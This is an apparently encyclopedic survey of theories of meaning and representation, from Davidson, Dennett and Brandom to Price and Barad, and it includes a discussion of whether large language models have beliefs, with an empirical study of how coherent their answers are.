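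Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. The linguist assumes that the speaker's beliefs are logically coherent, which helps her identify words such as "not" and "and". She also assumes that he believes what she would believe in his place, especially about things in plain view. She can then attribute enough beliefs to him to start working out what his words mean. The principle still allows her to attribute errors to him. If the cat was far away and the light was poor, a mistake is easier to explain than an odd meaning, so she should conclude that he made a mistake.

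She aims for a theory that starts from a finite vocabulary and gives the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true. One objection is that truth is too weak a test, because "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is as true as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", since snow is white and grass is green. Davidson replied that a theory connecting "Schnee" with grass would go wrong elsewhere, for example when German speakers point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee". The connections must also hold as laws, which means giving the right result even in circumstances that never arise, such as a world where grass is green and snow isn't white.

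For Davidson, interpretation requires charity, because an interpreter who cannot find enough coherence and truth in someone's utterances has no grounds for thinking that they mean anything. This gave him another reason to hold that people's beliefs are mostly true. One could object that an assumption may be false even if interpreters need it, and that two people who share a mistake would still understand each other. In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* Davidson answered by imagining an omniscient interpreter, who would use the same method and so find the speaker mostly right about the actual facts. But this helps only if the contents that such an interpreter would assign are the speaker's real contents, as interpretivism claims. Charity's guarantee of truth therefore depends on interpretivism and cannot be an independent argument for it.

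### Two speakers and a shared cause

The linguist assumes that speakers are responding to the rabbit and not to some nearer cause. Quine described her evidence as patterns of stimulation at the senses. *Davidson's Philosophy of Language of the Field Linguist* quotes a passage in which Davidson prefers to describe it in terms closer to those of the sentence itself, here, rabbits. His later idea of *triangulation* gave him a reason to treat the rabbit, and not a nearer cause, as what speakers are responding to.

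Suppose a child is learning the word "rabbit" from her father. She makes a similar sound on several occasions, and he notices that there was a rabbit each time. He responds to the rabbit and to her sound, and she responds to the rabbit and to his approval or correction. Because they stand in different places, different light reaches their eyes. If we trace each response back through its causes, the two lines meet at the rabbit. With only one creature, there would be a single line of causes and no reason to pick one point on it as the object of the thought. The father's corrections also let her discover her mistakes.

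Davidson thought this triangle was necessary for thought but not sufficient, since animals that, in his view, have no beliefs can also respond to each other and to a shared cause. Triangulation settles how far away the object is, but not how father and daughter classify what they see, because whenever they both respond to a rabbit, they also both respond to Quine's undetached rabbit parts.

### The intentional stance and the coin machine

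Dennett's standard is closer to successful prediction. His book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), as *Agents and Philosophy* summarises it, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. To predict a chess computer's moves, one could apply the laws of physics to its circuits (the physical stance) or work from what its designers built it to do (the design stance). It is usually much easier to take the *intentional stance*, which treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and ask what a player who wants to win and knows the position would do.

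Dennett uses a soft-drink machine, built in the United States to accept quarters, to explain what this means for content. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a state he calls Q, which means roughly that it has just received a genuine quarter. Some worthless metal discs, or slugs, also put it into Q, and those cases are errors. Only the purposes of its designers, owners and users, and nothing in the laws of physics, make the machine a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs.

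Now someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so the machine accepts both. All the objects below put it into the same physical state, but different ones count as mistakes:

| Object inserted | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | correct | error |
| Quarter-balboa | error | correct |
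| Slug | error | error |

Nobody has altered the machine's insides, but the state that used to mean *US quarter* now means *quarter-balboa*. Dennett calls the state QB when it has this new meaning. Following Ruth Millikan, he says that what the state means for the first coin in Panama depends on how the machine got there. If a drinks company chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, the state is QB from the first coin. If it arrived by accident, that first response means nothing, and the state becomes QB once people see that the machine is useful and start using it.

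The evidence for an interpretation therefore includes more than present behaviour. Davidson also thought history matters, and he denied that Swampman would mean anything by his first words.

Philosophers who believe in original intentionality can accept all this, because they think a machine has only the content that people lend it. They disagree with Dennett when he applies the same rules to people. He imagines that Jones travels to a planet where "schmorses" live in place of horses, and that only biologists with special equipment can tell the two apart. When Jones looks at a schmorse, Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about whether he wrongly believes he is seeing a horse or rightly believes he is seeing a schmorse. Dennett thinks that once we know all about Jones's history, behaviour and surroundings, there are no deeper facts to discover.

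Dennett supports this with another thought experiment. Suppose you want to sleep until the year 2401 and build a giant robot to protect your capsule. It must find energy, avoid danger, make plans and bargain with other robots without your help. If its states have only derived content because you built it for your own purposes, then human thoughts seem to have only derived content too, since natural selection built people as survival machines for their genes. Dennett acknowledges that the comparison is awkward because genes do not intend anything and so have no content to pass on.

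This weakens the claim that human content is derived in the way a gauge's is. But Dennett's opponents still need to explain why an engineer could not produce creatures whose thoughts have content if a process without intentions can. Fred Dretske replied in a letter to Dennett that a robot could acquire original intentionality through its own learning, but could not have it when first created. Dennett answered that if trial and error can give states content during one lifetime, it should be able to do so over the lifetime of a species.

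### Interpretations that fit equally well

Sometimes two interpretations fit everything a speaker does. In Dennett's example, people use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, another gaseous hydrocarbon, and they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane and right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. They know no chemistry, so nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions favours either meaning. Both categories also seem natural, so David Lewis's preference for natural referents may not decide between them. Dennett concludes that "there is nothing to tell".

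Quine concluded from such cases that there is no fact of the matter about what words mean. Davidson accepted that several interpretations can be equally good, but compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The same temperature is 32 degrees on one scale and 0 on the other, and this doesn't make temperature unreal. Similarly, Davidson thought that meaning is the structure common to all successful interpretations.

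The comparison suits Putnam's permutations, which change what every word stands for without changing when any sentence is true. It suits "glug" less well, because switching scales never changes what is being said about the weather, while switching interpretations changes whether the villagers made a mistake. An interpretivist can reply that the interpretations also assign different beliefs, so that the villagers either wrongly believed that the gas was methane or rightly believed that it was a gas of a broader kind. If both interpretations explain everything equally well, there is no answer to whether the villagers were wrong. That is tolerable in a few odd cases, just as we accept that some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. It would be intolerable if it happened everywhere, because nobody would ever definitely be wrong about anything.

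The permutations are also a problem for interpretivism. A radical interpreter tests her theory against whole sentences, so her evidence cannot show what a name such as "Nana" stands for. An interpretivist can accept this and say that only sentences have definite content, but then he gives up on explaining what makes a name stand for one thing. The alternative is to count naturalness among the standards for the best interpretation, as Lewis did.

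### Who interprets the interpreter

An interpreter assigns content using her own thoughts and sentences. If those have content only because someone else could interpret them, a regress seems to follow, like the one in which every inner map needs a reader.

The usual reply to the regress of interpreters is that a system needs to be interpretable, but nobody has to interpret it. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet, and a hermit could likewise have beliefs that nobody ever works out. This reply removes the need for actual interpreters, but it still explains a person's beliefs by what an interpreter would conclude, and a conclusion itself has content. Interpretivism would therefore be circular if it were meant to define content in terms that do not mention it. Davidson was not attempting such a definition. He thought it was folly to try to define truth, and he held that meaning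 belongs to the same cluster of concepts, which are too basic to reduce to anything simpler. He therefore does not offer the kind of account that Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Millikan were looking for.

Dennett offers more on this point, because he traces interpretable creatures back to natural selection, which involves no representation. But *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* reports the frequent complaint that he makes content depend on a stance people are free to adopt or not. The complaint is partly fair, since anyone can refuse to treat a chess computer as wanting to win. But refusing doesn't change whether its moves will be those of a player who wants to win, so interpretivists can say that the pattern in the moves is real whether or not anyone takes an interest in it.

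Another objection is that people seem to know directly what they mean. Saul Kripke found it bizarre to suggest that they lack such access to what they mean by "plus". On Dennett's view, a change of surroundings could alter what a person means, as the move to Panama did for the coin machine, while the person still felt sure of the meaning. Dennett accepts this, and thinks anyone who regards people as products of natural selection must give up the idea that thinkers have special authority over what their thoughts mean.

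### Right behaviour from the wrong mechanism

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine looks up a stored conversation that starts that way and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it obvious that the machine had no intelligence of its own. If he was right, behaviour is not enough for intelligence, and two systems that support the same interpretation could differ in whether they think at all.

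An interpretivist can point out that such a machine could never exist, because it would need too many entries. Real systems that rely on memorised answers usually make mistakes that reveal it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a small neural network that learned a kind of clock arithmetic. Early in training, it got every sum it had practised right but most new ones wrong. It learned a general method only later. Since interpretations have to fit what a system *would* do, its early failures on new sums count against saying that it could add at that stage.

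*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) separates two ways of arguing that language models lack minds. The robustness strategy tries to show that their humanlike behaviour fails to generalise, while the etiological strategy appeals to how the behaviour came about. Interpretivists can accept robustness arguments. Etiological arguments are harder for them to accept, because on their view a suspicious origin or mechanism matters only if it changes which interpretation is best. For Block's machine, they have to say either that it would have beliefs or that the best interpretation must also fit the system's internal workings. Many people find the first answer absurd. The second is more plausible, but then an observer who has seen only behaviour cannot be sure of having found the best interpretation.

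### Language models as subjects of interpretation

This choice matters in practice for large language models, which are easy to interpret as having beliefs. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretivism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that the systems people talk to are quasi-agents with *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as showing that belief. Interpretivists define belief itself this way. Chalmers calls his view *quasi-interpretivism* and stays neutral about whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, since most philosophers doubt that interpretable behaviour is enough for belief. He admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. For example,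 a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of a flat.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this postpones the interesting question, and that ELIZA, a very simple 1960s chatbot, would have quasi-desires too. He also points out that if a user tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once, which makes them look more like predictions of what to say in a given context. This is a good reason to distrust any single answer. But actors also say things they don't believe, and an interpreter who knows they are acting takes that into account.

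The villain also raises the question of what an interpreter should interpret. For Chalmers, it is a thread, the series of computations linked by a single conversation's memory, rather than the model or the hardware it runs on. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends interpretivist realism about the characters that emerge in conversations. It compares such a conversation to a game of Dungeons & Dragons, and rejects the suggestions that the user is only pretending alone or that a model with a mind is helping to simulate a character without one.

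Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet the interpretivist's standard for belief. Interpretivists attribute beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why a person who could act only through text would lack beliefs, so they don't think producing only text rules out beliefs in a model. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to share some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT offered more if it had previously played the responder. They take this as a sign of strategic ability, though earlier text in a conversation can also influence a model without any strategy.

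Coding agents are better evidence. They divide a task into parts, test their work and change their plans when a test fails. Beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job easily explain this behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein list some complications: users set the agents' goals, sessions often begin without any memory of earlier ones, and the agents' behaviour may come from a patchwork of competing influences. Only the patchwork seems a serious problem for an interpretivist, because employees also pursue goals that other people set and someone with amnesia still has beliefs.

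They consider instability the greatest threat, because small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour. One reply is that each session is a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Unless it leads to new predictions, either reply could excuse any inconsistency. They leave the question open and call for tests of how stable the outputs are.

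### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden number, a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases from each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

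Nine models each answered sixteen questions about every case. Three questions were about how likely the outcome was, and thirteen required a yes-or-no decision. One of these was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve covered four decision thresholds, each presented in three ways. For example, a 10 percent threshold might appear as an instruction to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 10 percent, as a statement that missing a case was nine times as bad as an unnecessary screening, or as a bet that gained nine points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. Someone who wanted only the best average result would say yes to all three whenever the probability was above 10 percent.

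Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number *z*, which lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question *j*, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0,

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The model becomes more likely to say yes as *z* rises, and β sets how sharply. If α is 2.2 and β is 1, it says yes half the time when *z* is about 0.10 and 69 percent of the time when *z* is 0.20. If α is 6.6 and β is 3, the halfway point is the same, but at 0.20 it says yes 92 percent of the time.

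The decoding rules must be restricted because, as Smolin and Wilder note, a single real number can encode any behaviour if the rules are flexible enough. Without limits, a good fit would be as uninformative as the alignments that Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted maps. Here the rules are simple, and allowing more flexible rules or a second hidden number made no detectable difference to the predictions.

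They fitted the rules on some cases and tested them on others, predicting a model's decisions from its probability judgements and vice versa. They measured success by *concordance*, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in answers. Less capable models did much worse. The predictions for the most capable models also remained accurate when the fitting had left out a way of presenting the decision, or a whole domain, and the rules were then tested on it. A single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

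Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may still have degrees of belief, even though they don't consistently act on them. The effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined for this.

They also tested whether beliefs belong to a model or to a particular conversation. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned about each of 30 cases per domain five separate times and gave five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Evidence from one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers given after another, but evidence from the same piece usually predicted them better. Some of what an interpreter would attribute therefore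 belongs to the model as a whole and some to the individual conversation, as one would expect from Chalmers's idea of threads.

For an interpretivist, these results are direct evidence that the strongest models have beliefs, at least about questions like these. They answer the worry about instability better than a few impressive conversations could, because the predictions might easily have failed. But they mainly test for coherence, which is only half of Davidson's principle of charity. Smolin and Wilder scored predictions against the model's other answers, not against the patients' actual health, so a model with consistent but false opinions about kidneys could have done just as well. Their design also assumes that the answers are about kidney disease, because the prompts are in the experimenters' own language. A radical interpreter would have to establish that from how the answers depend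 on the patients, and Davidson would ask which causes, besides text, the model and its users share.

A critic could also point to a much simpler program that calculates a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, then applies the right threshold to each of the sixteen questions. It would be almost perfectly coherent, but few people would say that it believed anything. An interpretivist can reply that the program handles only one kind of question, whereas language models handle three unrelated domains and much else. On this view, belief is a matter of degree, with the risk program near the bottom of the scale and a person much higher. Smolin and Wilder also supplied the goals in most of the decisions, so their test provides little evidence of what the models want, which matters if beliefs and desires must be attributed together.

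They grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The sceptic would probably ask what produces the coherence. The prompts told the models to reason before answering, so a capable model could produce this coherence by working out a fresh estimate each time and applying the stated rule. Someone who thinks a belief must be an inner state would care whether the same state arises inside the network for all sixteen questions, and whether changing it would change the answers. Only experiments on the network's internal activity can settle that.

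## Explaining language without a relation of representation

Richard Rorty thought that philosophers had created the gap between language and the world themselves by picturing the mind as a mirror. If knowledge consists of inner images of outer things, we have to ask how accurate those images are. Rorty wanted to abandon both the picture and the demand for a check that follows from it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001), Rorty's main argument is in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979). He thought the picture of the mind as a mirror of nature depended on dividing knowledge into what the world supplies and what the mind adds. He used an argument from Wilfrid Sellars against the first half and one from W. V. Quine against the second. Sellars denied that experience gives people anything that can support their beliefs without needing support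 itself. Quine denied that there is a sharp line between sentences that are true by meaning alone and sentences that depend on the facts, so no part of knowledge is purely the mind's own contribution. Without that division, Rorty saw no need for a general theory of how well minds mirror nature.

Rorty replaced the relation of representation with an account of what people let one another say. A driver who reads the gauge and says the tank is half full is entitled to say so, because people accept readings from working gauges. She loses that entitlement if a passenger points out that the needle sticks, and she can regain it by checking the tank with a dipstick. Rorty held that "we understand knowledge when we understand the social justification of belief", and that we then don't need to think of knowledge as accurate representation. He called this view *epistemological behaviorism*.

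Rorty held that the world affects what people believe only as a cause, never as a reason for describing things one way rather than another. He compared vocabularies to an anteater's snout, which suits the animal's way of life without representing anything. On his view, the vocabularies of physics and ethics can be compared by how well they serve a given purpose, but not by how close they are to reality.

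Rorty's mature view does not imply that a town can fill its tanks by agreeing that they are full, although this may seem to follow. He gave up trying to define truth, and a belief can be justified and still be false. He claimed only that people who aim at truth can do nothing more than justify their beliefs better. John McDowell raises a harder objection, that a creature can have beliefs only if the world can give it reasons as well as affect it causally. Rorty can reply, as Davidson did, that an empty tank causes a belief, and that the reason is this belief rather than the tank.

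But that answer assumes that what the tank causes is already a belief, whose content can conflict with other beliefs. A tank can also cause a rattle, which can't conflict with any belief, and Rorty's account of justification doesn't explain the difference.

### Content as a role in reasoning

Robert Brandom, a former student of Rorty's, tries to explain language without a relation of representation. His *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing* starts with a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees a red light. A person might respond to exactly the same lights with the same words, but the person knows what follows from something being red, what would be evidence for it, and what it rules out. Brandom's view, *inferentialism*, is that a sentence gets its content from its role in this kind of reasoning.

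One can describe how people use and understand the sentence "The tank is half full" without mentioning a relation between the word "tank" and a tank. Suppose a driver says it about a tank that holds 60 litres. A dipstick wet to the middle mark is evidence for the sentence. It follows from the sentence that there are about 30 litres in the tank, and anyone who accepts it can't also accept that the tank is dry. By asserting it, the driver takes on a commitment. Her passengers may use the sentence as a premise in their own reasoning, and may ask her to defend it. To understand her is to keep score, which means tracking what she is now committed to and entitled to.

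Brandom begins with whole sentences because only a sentence can give someone a reason. If the driver says "the tank" and stops, her passengers can't infer anything. Brandom credits Kant with this insight. It reverses the older approach, which started with what words stand for and used that to explain sentences.

What follows from a claim depends on what else a person believes. A driver who thinks the tank holds 40 litres will conclude from "The tank is half full" that it contains 20, while a driver who thinks it has a different capacity will reach a different figure. If the content of a sentence is its role in reasoning, the two drivers seem to mean different things by the same sentence, and it is unclear how one could inform or contradict the other. Brandom answers that they can still be talking about the same tank. On his account, people need the notion of aboutness because they have to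 use each other's claims despite having different beliefs.

### What people do with the word "about"

Suppose a speaker announces that the seventh god has just risen. A listener who does not believe in seven gods can make little of this. But if she learns that the seventh god is the sun, she can proceed as follows:

1. The speaker claims *that* the seventh god has just risen.
2. The listener herself accepts that the seventh god is the sun.
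3. She can therefore report that the speaker claims *of* the sun that it has just risen.
4. If she trusts the speaker, she can infer that it is morning.

The speaker need not accept the second step, and might be offended by it. Brandom's rule is that if B claims that F(*t*), and A accepts that *t* = *t*′, then A may say that B claims of *t*′ that F(it). Philosophers call a report with "that" *de dicto* and one with "of" or "about" *de re*. Brandom holds that the two describe the same belief but differ in who is responsible for the words. In his courtroom example, a prosecutor says that the defence attorney believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness. The attorney protests because he doesn't believe that pathological liars are trustworthy. The prosecutor should have said that the attorney claims *of* a pathological liar that he is trustworthy. This makes it clear that the attorney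 vouches for the man and that only the prosecutor calls him a liar.

On the same approach, to call someone's claim true is to endorse it, not to report that it has a special property. *A deflationist theory of intentionality?* interprets Brandom as extending this view to aboutness, so that words such as "about" do not describe a genuine property of mental states.

The account works equally well for things that have no effects. A student may make a claim about the largest number that is not the sum of the squares of distinct primes without knowing which number that is. A listener who knows that the number is 17,163 can say that the student's claim is about 17,163 and start checking it. Causal theories have trouble here, since numbers don't cause anyone to think of them.

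### Whether inference reaches particular things

Putnam's permutations are a problem for any account that relies on inference alone. They leave every truth value unchanged, so inferences that preserved truth before would still preserve it. "Nana is a cat" would play the same role in reasoning whether "Nana" stood for a cat or a cherry.

Besides inferring sentences from one another, Brandom's speakers say "That's red" when they see red things, and they act on what they accept. Someone who says "Nana is hungry" and then puts down a bowl for a cat is hard to interpret as talking about a cherry. These links between talk, perception and action rule out most ways of shuffling which words stand for which objects, but the links are causal, so they bring back the question of which cause determines what a word stands for.

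Brandom could say that a scorekeeper answers this in her own words, by reporting that the speaker is talking about the cat. But her report uses the word "cat", and another scorekeeper could ask what she means by it. Like van Fraassen's reply to Putnam, this answer doesn't explain how the word came to stand for cats.

Brandom's example of a hunter called Nicole illustrates the difficulty. Nicole wants to shoot a deer and mistakes a cow for one. Her own description of what she is doing explains why she pulls the trigger, but to explain why a cow gets shot, a bystander has to say that she believes *of that cow* that it is a deer. By Brandom's rule, the bystander can say this only if he accepts that the animal Nicole has in view is the cow. That is true because of where she is looking and where the cow is standing. Even if there were a real deer behind a hedge that fitted her description well,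 her belief would still be about the cow.

Brandom sets aside reports that attribute a special relation of knowledge or acquaintance with a thing, which he regards as a distraction from aboutness in general. That is reasonable for the seventh god and for 17,163, but in Nicole's case the ordinary report seems to depend on such a relation. Brandom's account explains very well what people do when they say what a claim is about, but it does not show that there is never a further fact for them to get right.

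Another worry is that the account is circular, because keeping score already involves thoughts about other people's commitments. Brandom replies that people can treat someone as committed, by relying on what she said or challenging it, before they have any words for beliefs. This reply makes the account less obviously circular, though it is debatable whether creatures without thoughts could treat anyone as committed. Brandom doubts that general arguments can settle whether to start from inference or from reference, and calls the considerations on each side "at best probative reasons, not dispositive ones".

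### Two notions that share a name

Huw Price's *Two Readings of Representationalism* compares philosophers to a child with a sticker book, who has to match stickers of the Sydney Opera House and a koala to outlines in a picture. The stickers are the statements people take to be true, and the picture is the world as natural science describes it. Some statements, such as "Torture is indefensible" and perhaps statements about probability, have no obvious match. Philosophers have looked for hidden matches, added new ones to the picture, rejected the statements as false, or kept them as useful fictions. Price thinks the problem comes from using the word "representation" for two different things.

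*Expressivists* deny that moral statements are meant to represent facts. On their view, calling torture indefensible expresses an attitude towards torture. Simon Blackburn developed this idea into *quasi-realism*, which also tries to explain why people argue over moral claims and call them true or false, as they do with descriptions.

Price wants to abandon the matching game. He distinguishes two notions of representation. An *e-representation* varies with something in its environment, or is in some sense meant to. His examples are the needle of a fuel gauge and the reading of a barometer. An *i-representation* is a representation because of its role in a network, such as the inferences that Brandom describes. The gauge's needle plays no part in reasoning until someone reads it. "Torture is indefensible" is an i-representation because people draw conclusions from it and demand reasons for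 it, whether or not it varies with anything in the environment.

Tracking something and making a claim are easy to confuse because both can go wrong by an external standard. A fuel gauge that shows half when the tank is dry does not match the fuel level as it should. A person who says that torture is sometimes fine can also be wrong, even if she thinks she is right. But Price holds that the standard for claims belongs to the practice of giving and asking for reasons, as winning belongs to chess. Speakers bind themselves to it simply by making claims.

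If we mistake the second standard for the first, we look for something that moral claims vary with, as a fuel gauge's needle varies with the fuel. We find nothing suitable in science, so it seems that either all moral claims are false or very peculiar facts make some of them true. Statements about probability raise the same problem. "There is a 70 percent chance of rain" does not vary with the weather as a barometer varies with the air pressure, and a dry afternoon does not refute it. Price holds that it is a statement about probability because of its connections with other such statements and with decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella or accept a bet. Once we have explained those connections, there is no separate object called chance left to find. He likens such statements to the figures in a pop-up book, which are attached to the page at the base but need not match anything printed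 on it.

Price extends this to all statements, including those of science, and calls the result *global expressivism*. Each explanation starts with how speakers use a vocabulary and ends with what its words are about. He doesn't deny that there are electrons, or that "electron" refers to electrons, but he regards the claim about reference as a truism that explains nothing. In a later paper, Price says that every declarative statement is an i-representation, but only some are also e-representations. "The tank is half full", said by someone who has just looked, is plausibly both.

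### Whether some talk still represents

Blackburn thinks Price goes too far. We can explain why people moralise by citing their need to cooperate and their feelings about cruelty, without mentioning any moral facts. It is much harder to leave trees out of an explanation of why people talk about trees. People have a word for trees because they live among them, bump into them and burn them. Blackburn takes this difference as a reason to keep the notion of representation for some kinds of talk and use expressivism for the rest.

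Price replies that the position is unstable. If expressivists can explain why moral talk looks descriptive, the same explanation should work for talk of trees, and then representation has nothing left to explain. Blackburn also accepts that calling a claim true adds nothing to making it, so he can't say that statements about trees are true in a stronger sense than moral ones. The second point is sound, but Blackburn can distinguish the two without using truth, by asking which things an explanation of each kind of talk has to mention. Price can accept this distinction too, though he would describe it as one between statements that are also e-representations and statements that are not.

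Allan Gibbard, another expressivist, argues that this is enough to restore the old relation for part of language. He distinguishes *denoting*, which any noun can do, from *tracking*, a natural relation between some words and things. He says that when people talk about the natural world, denoting just is tracking. Price thinks this is a category mistake for an expressivist. An expressivist who explains "wrong" by what people do with the word does not ask what wrongness consists of, and should treat "denotes" the same way. This is a fair criticism of Gibbard, but it gives people who are not expressivists about "denotes" no reason to agree with Price.

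A better reason to distinguish denoting from tracking is that what people say about fuel varies only loosely with the fuel in any tank. People lie, guess, ask questions and tell stories about tanks that never existed. Yet "The tank is half full" has the same content in a lie as in an honest report. Covariation is therefore a poor candidate for the general relation between words and what they stand for.

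Tracking remains important in a narrower role. Drivers rely on each other's fuel reports because careful speakers' reports vary with the fuel level, and reports that varied with nothing would be of little use to them. Price can grant this, since he counts tracking as one function of language among several. But his definition of an e-representation includes things that are meant to vary with their surroundings even when they don't, as it must if a gauge with a stuck needle is to count. Applying the definition to a frog therefore raises the question of whether the firing of its neurons is meant to vary with flies, food or small dark things. Price has good grounds for saying that moral and probabilistic talk does not need a relation of this kind. For gauges and frogs, the constitutive question of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another remains as open as it was when Dretske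 and Millikan took it up.

### Trusting signs more than things

Joseph Rouse, a philosopher of science, argues that the mistake begins with the belief that people have more direct access to signs than to things. *Posthumanist Performativity* (Barad, 2003) quotes a 1996 passage in which Rouse traces this belief to Descartes, who thought people had direct access to their own thoughts but not to the external world. Later philosophers applied the same idea to language, supposing that speakers know what their words mean but can only hope that those words fit the world. Rouse asks why anyone who doubts that language connects unerringly to things should think that it connects unerringly to meanings.

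A driver who sees a needle halfway across an unmarked dial in an unfamiliar car can't tell whether it shows fuel, oil pressure or temperature. To find out, she has to look at the wiring or the handbook, which are things in the world like the tank, so the sign here is no more accessible than what it stands for.

This is a good reply to anyone who presents the comparison argument as if we already knew the judgment and lacked only the object. A sceptic could respond by doubting both. Rouse's argument does not rule that out, but it removes the reason for treating the mind as a secure starting point for questions about everything else. His account also handles dials more easily than thoughts, since the driver seems to know that she is wondering about fuel without consulting a handbook. Rouse's best answer is that she could not wonder about fuel unless she were already at least a little familiar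 with cars.

Karen Barad, who trained as a physicist, calls our greater trust in representations than in things "a Cartesian habit of mind" and says it has a history. Barad cites Michel Foucault's claim that sixteenth-century Europeans regarded language as one of the forms the world takes, rather than as a medium for describing it. This shows that people need not treat representations and the world as two separate realms, though not that doing so is wrong. Barad also notes that scientific realists and social constructivists share this picture, although they see themselves as opponents. Realists say that theories represent nature and constructivists say that they represent what societies have made, but both place representations between people and the world.

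### Where the instrument ends

Barad's alternative, *agential realism*, starts from the physicist Niels Bohr's account of measurement. An experimenter needs an apparatus with fixed parts, such as a ruler nailed to a table, to measure a particle's position, and one with movable parts to measure its momentum. No part can be both fixed and movable, so one arrangement excludes the other. Bohr concluded that "position" has a definite meaning only when there is an arrangement for measuring it, and that a result belongs to the whole formed by the object and the apparatus, which he called a *phenomenon*.

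Light is another example. When it passes through two narrow slits, it forms a pattern of bright and dark bands, as waves do. If experimenters modify the apparatus to find out which slit each photon goes through, the bands disappear. It would be contradictory to say that light by itself is both a wave and a particle, but Bohr avoided the contradiction by taking each result to describe light together with a particular apparatus.

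The word *interaction* suggests two things that exist before they meet. Barad replaces it with *intra-action*, in which the object and the instrument become distinct only within the phenomenon. Barad calls this separation an *agential cut*, and a different apparatus makes a different cut. Barad therefore describes phenomena as "relations without preexisting relata" (relata are the things related). If Barad is right, representationalists are mistaken to start with words and things as already separate, because neither has definite boundaries until some practice draws them.

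The experimental results are not in dispute, and Bohr argued for his view that some concepts apply only where there is a suitable apparatus. Barad then moves from how physicists can describe things to what exists, and says openly that this step elaborates views Bohr left implicit. The physics does not require this step, since in Bohmian mechanics, a rival interpretation, particles have definite positions whether or not anyone measures them. Bohr seems to have used "phenomenon" for results obtained under stated conditions, not for the basic stuff of the world. In the 2003 article, Barad mostly asserts that all of reality works this way, including human bodies and the meanings of words, and refers readers to other work for the argument. Jaksland later concluded that agential realism is vindicated as an ontology, but took no position on whether this should encourage social theorists. *Epistemological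 Misgivings of Karen Barad's 'Posthumanism'* objects that agential realism still needs a sound theory of knowledge to support it.

The fuel gauge example suggests how much one can accept without the physics. A driver treats the float as part of the instrument, while a mechanic who suspects that it leaks treats it as the object and tests it with something else. So where the instrument ends and the object begins depends on what people are doing. But the float was in the tank before either of them took an interest in it. The example therefore supports the claim that practices settle which thing plays which role, but not the claim that the things first come to exist as separate things when those roles are settled.

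### The brittlestar's mistakes

Even if Barad is right about boundaries, we still need to explain what makes something a measurement of one thing and not another. Rouse answers on Barad's behalf in *The Conceptual and Ethical Normativity of Intra-active Phenomena*. A measurement has to leave marks that people can tell apart and reproduce. What it measures depends on what another arrangement would have to share with it to count as the same phenomenon again. "Position" is then a label for the differences that all arrangements of a certain kind reveal. But people need many other concepts to know which similarities matter, as Sellars said of the concept of green. So this account also relies on the connections among concepts that Brandom makes central.

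Barad's favourite example of a creature that copes without representations is the brittlestar, a relative of the starfish. Its skeleton doubles as its visual system, and it has no central processor in which representations could come between sensing and moving. It flees from predators, and its life depends on getting this right.

Rouse agrees that the brittlestar is directed at what matters to it, but he doubts that it can be *mistaken*. If it flees from a harmless shadow, he thinks its response is only wasteful or abnormal. Being mistaken requires a partly independent set of performances, such as a language, in which each performance has a meaning because of its relation to others. What someone says can then conflict with what is good for them. For example, a driver who says that the tank is half full when it is nearly empty has said something false, even if the remark only does her good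 by calming a nervous passenger and she arrives safely.

Millikan would say that the brittlestar misrepresents the shadow as a predator, since the response exists only because a predator was sometimes there. Rouse can accept that history and still deny that it adds a representation, because the animal's sensitivity to light, and the way of life that sensitivity serves, already explain why it flees.

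## Explaining thought and behaviour without inner representations

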